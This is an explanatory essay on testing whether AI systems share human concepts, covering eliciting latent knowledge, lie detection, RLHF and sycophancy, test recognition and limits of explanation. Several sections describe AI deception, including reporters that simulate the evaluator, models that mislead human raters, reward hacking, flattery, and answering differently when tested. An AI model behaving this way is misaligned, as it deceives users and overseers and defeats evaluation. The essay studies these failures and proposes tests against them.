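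This affects how much an interview can reveal. After the swap, the model called a Spanish passage French when asked to name its language, but still wrote Spanish when asked in a separate trial to continue the passage. Its report relied on a different representation from the one that guided its writing. The researchers created that mismatch deliberately, but similar ones could arise naturally and might contribute to the gap between how well models explain concepts and how well they apply them. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat these interventions on the Claude models, although readouts of the same kind exist for some open models.

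### Whether growing models become more alike

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that as models become larger and more capable, their internal representations converge, so that different models increasingly represent the same items as similar, even when some learned from pictures and others from text. They reasoned that fewer ways of representing the world work for many tasks than for a few, so capable models should approach a common representation of the reality behind their data. If human concepts are also close to that representation, a tester could expect models to share more of them over time.

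*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) collects findings that point this way, from children's concept learning, recordings of brain activity, the perception of smells and the odd-one-out maps. Du and colleagues compared their maps with patterns of activity in people's brains. On one measure, Gemini's map matched the brain activity about 85% as well as the human map did, and ChatGPT-3.5's matched it about 60% as well.

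Size may not be what brings representations closer to human ones, though. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compared image networks that had the same structure, training images and random starting point, and differed only in their training goal. Networks trained on a language model's embeddings matched people's judgements of scene similarity better than those trained to assign category labels. In the study by Shani and colleagues, BERT-large, an old model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 for agreement with human categories, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

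Hewitt and colleagues accept that the gap between human and machine concepts may have seemed to narrow while machines were approaching human ability, but they expect superhuman systems to widen it. They point to AlphaGo and to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as signs that machines are on track to surpass people. They also cite research in which grandmasters learned chess concepts that a program had developed on its own.

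The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a system could judge the similarities among tomatoes, tables and wine exactly as people do and also have thousands of concepts that no human has. Odd-one-out studies can't reveal these extra concepts, because researchers choose the objects from things people already have names for. The evidence for convergence therefore suggests that capable models will share many everyday concepts with people, but it gives little reason to expect that they will have no others. Models may also converge on one another and still differ from people.

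### What a matching map leaves open

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) had GPT models judge the similarity of pairs of items such as colours and musical pitches (*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*). The models' colour judgements reproduced the colour wheel, on which red, yellow, green and blue form a circle.

On an ideal colour wheel, the similarity of two colours depends only on the angle between them. A system could use every colour word for the colour a third of the way further round. Shifting both colours by 120 degrees leaves the angle between them unchanged, so the system would give all the right similarity judgements while using every word for the wrong colour. Real colour similarities are less regular, and a tester could expose the mistake by asking the system to point to something red. But she would then be relying on the system's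 contact with red things as well as on similarity.

Similarity judgements also give little information about where a concept ends. Anna and Ben would both choose "teapot" as the odd one out from "second cousin", "nephew" and "teapot", although they disagree about adopted children. To find their disagreement this way, a tester would have to use individual relatives as the three items, including an adopted one.

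#### Who chooses the label?

The mathematics produces dimensions with numbers, and researchers then name them. Du and colleagues gave each dimension one label, such as "animal-related", based on the objects with the largest weights on it, but they acknowledged that every dimension combines several attributes.

Language models can also suggest labels, but researchers still have to choose among them. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), three language models described 1,059 dimensions from grids of 64 images. For one grid, Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned dials, wheels and antique finishes, while GPT-5.6 Luna mentioned reflective materials and centred compositions. Both noticed that many of the objects were round. A researcher could reasonably name that dimension "round", "metallic" or "close-up photograph", and each name would lead to different predictions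 about a wooden ball. The study concludes that descriptions by models are informative but can't simply replace human judgements.

Hewitt and colleagues treat the hope of finding something humanlike as a confirmation bias, and this hope can also influence the choice. They ask why, if researchers had really found a model's concept of safety, AI companies' safety teams wouldn't already be using it. The readouts from Claude have a similar limitation because they consist of words and parts of words from the model's vocabulary. A concept that no human has could appear only under the nearest existing word, or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues note a milder case with number words. Their swaps may have failed because the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or because the words don't match how it represents those numbers.

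A researcher can test a label in much the same way as a model's description of its own words. They could give the label to someone who hasn't seen the images and ask that person to predict which new objects will have large weights. The new objects should include near misses, such as a wooden ball and a square metal box. If the predictions fail, the label is poor, however well it fitted the original images.

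### When the evidence disagrees with conversation

A model's answers often don't match its internal representations. For each of two open models, Du and colleagues compared a similarity map built from the model's stated choices with one built from its internal representations. The maps correlated at 0.55 for Llama 3.1, which handles only text, and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which also handles images.

| | Stated choices and people | Internal numbers and people |
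|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Qwen2-VL's answers looked much more human than its internal representations did. But the researchers took those representations from the part of the model that processes images, before the part that handles language. The answers may be more human simply because the language part contributes to them. A tester who finds a mismatch like this should repeat the comparison at later layers before concluding that the answers are misleading.

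The concepts a model appears to have can also depend on the kind of question it is asked. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), a model's lists of features, such as "has wings", accounted for 89% of the variation in people's ratings of how similar pairs of things were, but its odd-one-out choices accounted for only 69%. People's concepts kept much the same structure across tasks. Newer models may be more stable, but a tester should use at least two kinds of question before comparing a system's answers with its internal representations.

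If the lawyer's system gives the right verdicts on a large random sample of family trees, the 3/*n* bound holds for cases like those in the sample, however strange the system's internal numbers look. Intervening on those numbers is most useful for cases unlike those in the sample. Suppose the developer finds that removing "adopted" from the internal numbers never changes a verdict, but changing the child's surname often does. The system may have been right so far only because most of the adopted children in the sample had taken the family's name. The lawyer can then test this with new family trees in which adopted children keep their birth names.

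## When the system answers as the tester expects

The lawyer's new family trees will be informative only if the system decides them as it would decide real claims. It might instead work out which verdict she expects and give it. A model trained to predict human writing could learn a lot about a tester from her wording and choice of questions. GPT-4.5 won more Turing tests when it was given a persona closer to the judges' idea of a human. Similarly, a system that can predict a tester's answers can pass any conversational test she can mark, even if it behaves differently elsewhere.

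Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that a system which keeps track of what a user knows could also use that knowledge to explain itself in conversation, as a good teacher would. They accept that such conversations are poorly suited to high-stakes safety work if the system may be deceptive.

### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

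*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while the owner watches through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the video so far and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge each plan by the predicted video. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake can produce the same video as a plan that stops a thief.

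To predict that picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the swap. So the owner would like to ask the system whether the diamond is still there. Developers add a second part, the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They train it on scenes simple enough for people to know the right answer. This training could produce either of two reporters:

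- The direct translator looks up what the predictor has worked out. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and puts the result in human terms, such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's bag".
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and reports that.

Suppose the developers train the reporter on 10,000 scenes that people can check. The system later processes 100 scenes in which the diamond is gone but nobody could tell from the video.

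| Scenes | Reporter | Answers that match a person's | Answers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 that people can check | Direct translator | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 that people can check | Human simulator | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 with invisible tampering | Direct translator | 0 | 100 |
| 100 with invisible tampering | Human simulator | 100 | 0 |

Training corrects a reporter only when its answers differ from the human ones. The translator and the simulator both match the human answers on all 10,000 scenes, so those answers can't select between them. Adding the other 100 scenes would favour the simulator, because people would label all of them wrongly. Ordinary mistakes have the same effect. If people mislabel 50 of the 10,000 scenes, a simulator that copies their mistakes still matches all 10,000 labels, while the translator matches only 9,950.

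The two reporters apply the sentence "the diamond is in the vault" to different sets of cases. The simulator applies it whenever a person watching the video would believe it. Like quaddition, this matches human use in every case anyone has checked. But someone who suspects quaddition can ask for 68 + 57 and check the answer, while no one watching the video can check an answer about tampering that the video doesn't show.

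Simulating the tester's verdict does little harm when she can see everything relevant. If the lawyer types out a complete family tree, the verdict she would reach is nearly always the one her concept requires. The risk is greater when the system has information she lacks, such as an adoption recorded in a file she hasn't read, because the verdict she would reach may then be wrong.

### Remedies and counterexamples

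Christiano and his co-authors treated their research as a game in which one side proposes a way to train an honest reporter and the other describes a conceivable case where the method would fail. Six of their proposals are below.

| Proposed remedy | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Have a person tamper with the vault and label the scenes | That person knows about tricks a viewer would miss | The simulator could imitate a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of |
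| Use AI assistants to teach people what the system knows | People could then label harder scenes | Training a predictor may cost less than explaining what it has learned, so people stay behind |
| Have people adopt the model of the world that predicts best | They would know what the system knows | That model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" |
| Prefer the simpler reporter | Simulation requires a whole model of a person | If the predictor is large enough, translating it is more complicated than simulating a person |
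| Prefer the faster reporter | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | Working out what a person would think may be quick in the training scenes |
| Compare answers across many scenes | A simulator reports tampering only when people could see it | The simulator could give whatever answers look consistent to people |

The case of the missing diamond is the closest to a difference in concepts. A predictor might represent only atoms, or patterns that people have no name for. People who adopted its model would predict the video extremely well and still not know how to use the model to tell where the diamond is. Christiano and his co-authors call this an ontology mismatch.

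In early 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, ran a contest for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*. One winning idea used a series of robberies in which the thief puts a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera. The screen takes one second to go up in the first robbery, half a second in the second, and a quarter in the third. By the tenth it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames of the video. Almost nothing has changed since the ninth robbery, so the translator's answer should stay the same, but the simulator switches to reporting that the diamond is safe. Developers could penalise such jumps. The counterexample is a predictor that stores facts as sentences. A small internal change, such as inserting "not", would reverse the facts, so an honest reporter's answers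 would jump too.

A tester can borrow the idea without training anything. The lawyer could give the system a full set of family records and tell it in one conversation that she has read them all and in another that she has read only the first ten pages. The right verdict is the same in both, so if the system's verdict changes, its answers depend on what she is likely to believe. This works only when she knows the records, though, and a system that expected the comparison could pass it.

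These counterexamples are weaker than they may look, because each only has to be possible, not likely. Training might still usually produce an honest reporter. Christiano himself estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved part of the pessimistic case. They considered training that rewards the answers an evaluator believes are correct. If the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern that the system can learn, every system that earns the highest reward under all conditions is a simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training based only on behaviour may still produce a simulator.

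This second result rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often training goes wrong or rule out methods that use a system's internals. The proof assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the difficulty would remain even for a system that shared every human concept.

### Reading the answer from inside

Probes of a model's internal numbers offer a way to test it without relying on the reporter's answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to follow a wrong rule when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly otherwise. Under one rule for addition, the accepted answer was the true sum with its first digit raised by one, so 25 + 38 was 73 instead of 63.

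The researchers trained probes only on easy questions that the models answered truthfully, then applied them to hard questions with "Bob" in the prompt. They scored each probe by how well it ranked true statements above false ones. On this measure, the best method recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers, so the models had evidently kept much of the information needed for the right answer. Another method, which looked for unusual internal patterns, rated an untruthful case as more unusual than a truthful one 95% of the time. But the models were small, and their untruthful behavior was artificial and triggered by a single name.

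Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) got less encouraging results than earlier tests in *Did you lie?*, which tested four lie detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. When a prompt told models to lie, the three detectors that used internal numbers or word probabilities had a typical accuracy between 0.81 and 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing. Their typical accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on 13 models that the researchers had trained to conceal something. The fourth detector, which read the models' written reasoning, still scored 0.82 on these models, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed what they were concealing. The paper concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

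They also found a problem with earlier tests of this kind. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to represent it as green, or may only produce the words. It isn't lying in either case, so a detector that finds no lie may be right. To show that a model believes something other than what it says, researchers need another way to detect its beliefs, which is the problem they started with.

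In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. This let the researchers study false answers without training a model to lie. When asked the same question repeatedly, the models often gave false answers but sometimes gave true ones. When asked to judge its own answers, a model identified the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did. The researchers tried many ways of getting truthful answers, and several helped, but none eliminated false answers completely.

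A tester can look for the same sign by asking a question many times in fresh conversations, then asking the system in another conversation which answers are true. The censored models were an easy case because the researchers already knew the facts and could recognise false answers.

### Approval without correctness

Developers also reward language models for answers that people approve of, which is close to rewarding a human simulator. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues measured how much approval and correctness can differ. They used programming problems and questions about long passages, because a computer could check the answers to both. They trained a model with human feedback, then had people with relevant expertise judge its answers from before and after the training.

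*The Policy Cliff* (2025) reproduces one set of results, in which performance as people judged it rose by 9.4 points while actual performance fell by 1.8. This can happen if people become worse at spotting wrong answers. Suppose that before training half of a model's answers are right, and people approve 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is 60%. After training only 48% are right, but people now approve 60% of the wrong ones:

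0.48 × 0.8 + 0.52 × 0.6 ≈ 0.70

Approval has risen by ten points although the answers are slightly worse. Wen and colleagues therefore also recorded how often people accepted wrong answers. For this measure, they used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that a change in which questions it got wrong could not affect the comparison.

Their models are old now, but later research found a similar failure when an AI evaluator took the place of people. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's accuracy improved and then collapsed, while its reward kept rising. Its written reasoning became formulaic and disconnected from the task, which a tester could notice. Giving the evaluator the true answers to just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

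This helps testers who can get some independent answers. The lawyer could have a program trace the family trees, then compare its answers with the system's. If she approves more of the answers from a new version of the system, but they match the program's no more often, the system has become more convincing without becoming more accurate. No independent answers exist for the vault, so its testers can't get even 1%.

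### Agreement with the user

A system can most easily simulate a belief that the user has just stated. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes led models to agree with the user rather than tell the truth. Researchers call this habit sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a bias in people's preferences passes into the reward and then into the model's behaviour.

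A challenge can have a similar effect even when it expresses no view. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the question "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers. It suggests that this happens because models have learned to treat such a question as evidence of a mistake. A tester who tries this should also repeat the original question without the challenge, since some answers change between runs anyway.

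To test for flattery, the lawyer can show the system each family tree in three fresh conversations. In one she says she thinks the boy is a second cousin, in another she says she thinks he isn't, and in the third she gives no opinion. If the verdicts change to match her opinion, she can't use them to judge the system's concept. She must word her opinions as guesses about the case, because a statement such as "adopted children count under this will" is an instruction that the system should follow. A colleague who doesn't know her view could provide a check from outside the conversation by writing the questions and comparing the verdicts with an answer key.

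Developers can also try to train the habit away. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) had a small model judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was right. They deliberately rewarded it for agreeing even when the user was wrong. Each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed, and this reward was larger when the evaluator was easier to sway. After training, they told the model that its evaluator could not be swayed at all, which no training prompt had said. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without these descriptions.

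The method describes a better evaluator and relies on the model's ability to answer as that evaluator would want. It worked in six of nine runs on sums that a child could check. Nobody knows whether a model can work out what an evaluator who can't be fooled would accept on questions that no person can answer.

### Recognising a test

A system might respond to being tested as well as to the tester's opinions. Cooney and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems in establishing what a model believes. One model they trained gave uncritical praise to anyone who seemed to be a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and balanced feedback to everyone else. They deliberately built in this behaviour, so it shows that a model can treat testers differently, but not how often models learn to do so without being designed to.

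A statistical bound can be wrong even if the system recognises only some of the test questions. Suppose a system would disagree with the lawyer on 10% of real cases, but it recognises 97% of test questions and answers those as she would. It would then disagree with her on only 0.3% of test questions. The chance of no disagreements in 300 questions is 0.997³⁰⁰, or about 41%. If that happens, the lawyer would wrongly conclude that the system disagrees with her on less than 1% of cases.

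A system may do this without any bad intention, by applying a definition more carefully when a question looks like an exam. Either way, the sign is that it answers tidy test questions differently from the same cases in ordinary working documents. The lawyer can remove the names, dates and phrasing that mark a question as invented, or mix her test cases in with real claims. She can also have people review a random sample of the decisions the system has already made at work, which involves no test for it to recognise.

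Kim and colleagues propose that researchers with access to a model's internals talk with it while altering its internal numbers, much as a neurosurgeon talks with an awake patient during an operation. A misleading account would then have to stay consistent with whatever the alterations revealed. The method is still a proposal, and most testers couldn't try it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) notes that outside auditors of unreleased models can generally only send text and read the replies.

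### Questions the system has seen before

A system can also give the expected answers without modeling the tester if the questions, or very similar ones, were in its training text. Whether a monk is a bachelor is one such question. Questions about second cousins may be another, because genealogy guides explain the relationship with the same few family trees.

Organisers of public benchmarks deal with this by keeping questions secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a puzzle benchmark whose organisers report the best scores only on private and semi-private questions. For the second edition, they had members of the public try the puzzles and kept only those that at least two people had solved. Without this check, a low score on the secret questions might have meant only that those questions were unfair.

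The lawyer can compare published cases with new ones that she writes herself and keeps offline. If the system gets 95 of 100 published cases right and 80 of 100 new ones, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The new cases might still be harder, so she should give both sets to colleagues. If they find the two sets equally difficult, the higher score on the published cases probably came from the system's training text, and she should use the lower score.

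## The argument that far more capable systems must simplify or be unintelligible

A system might answer honestly, regardless of what the tester expects, and still mislead her because what it has worked out is too complicated to explain. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argued that this will happen with any AI system far more capable than people. Such a system can either shorten its explanations, making them inaccurate, or give full explanations that people cannot understand.

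### The dilemma and the loan example

Yampolskiy defines two limits. Unexplainability means that, for certain decisions, no explanation can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that, for certain decisions, no human can completely understand a 100% accurate explanation. Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully understand a tic-tac-toe program, and he is mainly concerned with superintelligent systems working on new problems in unrestricted fields.

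His main argument runs as follows:

1. A large neural network's decision depends on an enormous number of factors, perhaps billions, each of which counts according to its weight.
2. A complete explanation has to report all of them. It is then just a copy of the network, and a person who couldn't follow the network can't follow the copy.
3. A shorter explanation leaves some factors out. They contributed to the decision, so the explanation is inaccurate.
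4. Therefore no explanation of such a decision is both accurate and comprehensible.

He illustrates this with a program that looks at 100 facts about a person and decides whether to approve a loan. He gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the program approves a loan when the total score is above zero. Income and years in the present job together add 6 points, and each of the other 98 facts takes away 0.1:

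6 − (98 × 0.1) = 6 − 9.8 = −3.8

The program refuses the loan. If it explains itself by naming only the two facts that counted most, the listener will expect an approval.

But a better explanation fits in one sentence: "Income and job history counted strongly in her favour, but 98 small points outweighed them." It predicts the right decision. The applicant can also see from it that no single fact is to blame, since she would have to remove 39 of the small points to bring her score above zero. One sentence is enough because the 98 facts count equally. If each had its own weight, the same sentence would still predict the refusal, but she would need a longer explanation to know which facts to address first.

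Real networks are harder to summarise because the effect of one factor can depend on others. A large debt, for example, might matter only when income is low. A hundred facts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and any of these could have its own effect.

The third step is the weakest, because leaving something out is different from getting it wrong. Yampolskiy's own example of talking down to a listener shows the difference. A five-year-old who asks where babies come from may hear that a seed from the father and an egg from the mother join together, or that a stork brings them. Both answers are short, but a child could work out that a baby needs two parents only from the first.

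### The counting argument

Yampolskiy also offers a mathematical argument. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the whole model but keep everything relevant to the decision. He compares this to lossless compression, which shrinks a computer file so that the original can be restored exactly. One can write any decision, together with the model and data behind it, as a string of zeros and ones, and mathematicians have proved that no such method can shorten every string.

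The proof only requires counting. There are eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter ones: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11 and the empty string. A method that shortened all eight would have to give at least two of them the same short version, and then nobody could tell which original to restore. In general, there are 2ᴺ strings of length *N* and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones.

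The result is correct, and Yampolskiy could have made it stronger. A method that saves at least ten digits has to use descriptions of at most *N* − 10 digits, and there are only 2ᴺ⁻⁹ − 1 of those. So it can shorten fewer than one string in 512 by ten or more digits.

But most of these strings look like the results of tossing a coin. Computers can compress ordinary text and pictures because text and pictures contain patterns. A good decision depends on patterns too. If nothing about loan applicants were related to whether they repay, no network could predict repayment better than chance. The pattern a network uses may still take millions of numbers to describe, so Yampolskiy could be right about some decisions. But the counting argument doesn't show that any actual decision is among the strings that can't be shortened.

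Length is also a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. A compressed copy of a novel is shorter than the novel, but nobody can read it. A list of coin tosses can't be compressed, but it contains nothing to misunderstand. Yampolskiy quotes earlier research that also distinguishes how much information a string contains from how hard it is to understand.

His appeal to Kurt Gödel has a similar gap. Gödel proved that some true mathematical statements have no proof within a given set of rules. Yampolskiy pairs decisions with mathematical statements and explanations with proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He acknowledges that this pairing need not preserve what the decisions are about, so the argument gives no reason to think that a loan decision has no explanation.

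He argues elsewhere that a human mind can't fully understand a mind with many more possible states. This may be true if full understanding means holding a copy of every state. But people understand addition, which has infinitely many cases, without storing each sum.

### Explanations for a purpose

People don't meet Yampolskiy's standard of complete accuracy either. He points out that most people can't say how they recognise a face, and that split-brain patients in experiments made up reasons for what they had done. He takes this as evidence that the limit applies to every sufficiently complex intelligence. But if it does, failing to meet the standard doesn't make a machine less trustworthy than the people we already rely on.

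Most listeners need much less than a complete account. The loan applicant wants to know what she could change. A regulator wants to know whether the applicant's sex affected the result, and a developer investigating a mistake wants to know what caused it. An explanation accurate enough for one of these purposes can be useless for the others.

When an explanation is too long to take in as a whole, a listener can also ask about any part of it. Yampolskiy's ideal explanation is a proof that the decision is correct. His example is a chess program that justifies a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has three legal replies each time, the full proof contains 3¹¹, or 177,147, lines of play. Nobody would read them all, but a doubtful opponent can ask what happens if the king goes to the corner and then follow one line of 12 moves, while a simple program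 can check the rest.

This works well in chess because the rules determine every reply that needs checking. In other cases the listener may not know what to ask. If the loan program's explanation covers only income and job history, a bank manager has no particular reason to ask about the applicant's postcode. Whoever simplifies an explanation chooses what to leave out, and the listener can't easily judge that choice without seeing the omitted parts.

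Yampolskiy warns that an advanced system could exploit this by fitting its explanations to a particular person's mental capacity and telling lies that person would find highly believable. Even an honest system has to guess which details the listener would want. Some researchers have proposed that AI systems give competing explanations to a human judge, and Yampolskiy is surprised that anyone would expose people to the risk of such lies. The proposal partly addresses omission, because a rival system could mention the postcode. But the judge would still have to decide whether the postcode mattered, and either system could mislead her about that.

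Asking about randomly chosen parts makes it harder for a system to hide a weak point. Suppose an explanation consists of ten million claims, and a tester checks 300 at random and finds no errors. By the 3/*n* bound, she can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the claims are false, which still allows for nearly 100,000 false ones. This may be acceptable if each claim has only a small effect on the decision, but it isn't for the queen sacrifice, where one overlooked reply could ruin the plan.

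#### Measuring what a short explanation loses

A tester can also measure how much a simplification leaves out, even if she doesn't understand the whole system. She gives the explanation to a group of people and asks them to predict the system's decisions about randomly chosen new applicants. A second group makes the same predictions without the explanation. If the first group is right 95% of the time and the second 60%, the short explanation is a good guide to decisions about applicants like these. If both groups are right 60% of the time, the explanation hasn't helped people predict the system's decisions.

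This test measures how well an explanation serves one purpose, so it can show that a simplification is good enough for that purpose even if Yampolskiy is right that it isn't completely accurate. But the test works only for decisions that the system makes many times, because an explanation of a single unprecedented decision gives people no other decisions to predict.

### Wittgenstein's lion

So far the listener has had all the concepts she needs, and the difficulty has been the amount of detail. A stronger claim is that a superintelligent system would use concepts that people could never acquire. Yampolskiy expresses this claim by adapting Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we wouldn't be able to understand it, replacing the lion with a superintelligence explaining itself.

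He supports the claim by pointing out that adults have to oversimplify when they talk to small children, and he thinks the gap between a superintelligence and an adult may be larger than the gap between an adult and a child. He predicts that people can't grasp any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ tests rank people against one another. On the usual scale, 250 would be ten standard deviations above the average, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a concept to require such a score.

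The remark about the lion doesn't help him much, because philosophers disagree about what Wittgenstein meant. An obvious objection is that we would understand a lion perfectly well if it spoke English. *Understanding the Lion for Real* (Sandis, 2025) begins with a scene from C. S. Lewis's *The Magician's Nephew* in which a lion speaks. The children are shocked to hear it, but its words are ordinary ones such as "love", "think" and "speak".

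Other remarks by Wittgenstein suggest a different reading. Schroeder, in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*, compares the lion remark with one in which Wittgenstein says that some people seem to others impossible ever to understand, and gives Englishwomen as an example. Wittgenstein presumably didn't think that Englishwomen used untranslatable words. In another article, Sandis finds in these passages a distinction between understanding a person and understanding what the person's words mean. On this reading, we might know what each of the lion's sentences meant and still not understand the lion, because we don't share its way of life.

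If this is right, the difficulty doesn't come from superior intelligence, since lions aren't cleverer than people. A system no more capable than a person could be just as hard to understand if its existence were different enough from ours. It could agree with the curator about every vessel she calls a squat cup, and she might still have no idea why it cared about vessels.

### Humans who serve ants

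Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, illustrates a gap in concepts more directly. He asks how people could tell a superintelligent system what they want when it has options that human concepts hardly fit. Nobody can give a direct example of an option that no human could imagine, so he imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and writes short memoirs by these humans. Four are summarised below.

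| Memoir | What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Act freely, with a reward for killing anteaters near the colonies | They breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies in order to kill them |
| 4 | Study the world and tell the ants what they learn, but not intervene | They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills many ants |
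| 5 | Act on what they learn, but only in ways that the ants can recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
| 7 | Do what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand | A council argues over the answer and has some ants flown at close to the speed of light |

In the second memoir, the ants would learn very little by questioning the humans. If they asked whether the humans killed anteaters, the humans could truthfully say yes, and that answer would match the anteater deaths the ants had seen. The ants couldn't ask about the farms, because they have no concept of a farm. Conitzer contrasts this with familiar stories about AI disasters, in which people should have seen the problem coming. In his story, nobody could explain the problem to the ants even afterwards.

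The fourth memoir is closer to a conversational test. An ant that checked whether humans shared its concepts of food and predators would correctly find that they did, but the test would give it no idea of what the humans knew about fungus. In the seventh memoir, the humans have given up asking the ants directly and rely on interpreting their behaviour. Conitzer doubts that there is any answer to what ants would want in situations they can't comprehend, because ants that could comprehend them would be very different creatures.

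#### Is the gap that large?

This argument depends on the premise that a superintelligent system would surpass people roughly as much as people surpass ants. Conitzer adopts this premise to see what would follow, and then discusses why researchers might be thinking of a smaller gap. One possibility is that AI will not go much further than people. It might understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute to decisions if they had enough time and help.

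Conitzer doubts this. Humans appeared only recently, so he finds it implausible that they are already close to the greatest intelligence possible. He thinks it more plausible that language, culture and help from AI will let people keep learning, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing important lies beyond their understanding. He cites quantum physics as a possible sign of a limit, because a century after its development people still seem to have made little progress towards understanding it intuitively.

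But quantum physics is weak evidence for his view. Physicists can calculate with it, teach it and correct one another's mistakes. If we judge by use, they have its concepts, even if they can't picture what it describes.

The analogy also hides the fact that people, unlike ants, can ask what a farm is, draw a diagram or spend ten years studying infectious disease. The dispute is about how much these abilities will help people understand a far more capable system.

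### Could anyone recognise an alien concept?

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Donald Davidson (1974) argued that the idea of completely alien concepts makes no sense. He examined the claim that people may organise the world by concepts so different that what one person says has no counterpart in another's language. He proposed translation as the test. If two languages can be translated into each other, their speakers can share one set of concepts, so a completely different set would require a language we couldn't translate at all.

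It is unclear how we could know that something was a language if we couldn't translate any of it. Davidson considered simply saying that anything we can't interpret isn't speech, but he wanted an argument for this. After rejecting several ways of describing alien concepts, he turned to the remaining one, a language whose sentences are largely true but can't be translated. He replied that we don't understand truth in another language apart from translation. For example, we explain what makes the German sentence "Es regnet" true by saying that it is true if and only if it is raining, and "it is raining" is a translation of the sentence. Without a translation, he argued, we don't know what we are claiming when we call the sentence true.

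Davidson also considered reaching an alien language through a chain of translators. In his example, we can translate Saturnian into English and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asked how we would know that a Saturnian was translating. If the Saturnian said so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated him correctly. The same question arises if developers use a moderately capable AI system to explain a much more capable one. The tester can question only the moderately capable system, and she can't tell from its fluent English whether it is translating or making something up.

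Davidson's argument is much weaker against concepts that are only partly beyond us. He accepted that one language may have a simple word for a set of things that no word in another language picks out. We can make sense of such a gap when we can translate most of the rest of the language. A language model that discusses cups and cousins in good English provides plenty of shared background, so Davidson's argument doesn't rule out the machine-only concepts that Hewitt and colleagues expect.

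Davidson concluded that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from ours. Critics can reply that such concepts might exist anyway, but his conclusion is still a useful warning for testers. If a system produces only text that nobody can interpret, a tester has no reason to think it is expressing a superior concept rather than none.

#### People who stay nine years old

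Thomas Nagel attacked Davidson's position in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) recounts how Nagel asked his readers to consider people with a permanent mental age of nine, who will never be able to think about some things that the rest of us can. There could equally be beings who grasp things that we never could. Nagel thought it absurdly self-important to suppose that the universe contains only what human minds can conceive.

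Edward objects that this explains why people find it natural to believe in truths beyond them, but doesn't address Davidson's reasons for denying it. Nagel never discusses the argument about truth and translation.

The comparison does suggest how people might get evidence of abilities beyond their own. A child who can't follow an adult's reasoning can still see that the adult wins every game. Similarly, people could see that AlphaGo had won before anyone understood move 37. But a win doesn't show whether the winner used a new concept or only calculated further ahead with familiar ones.

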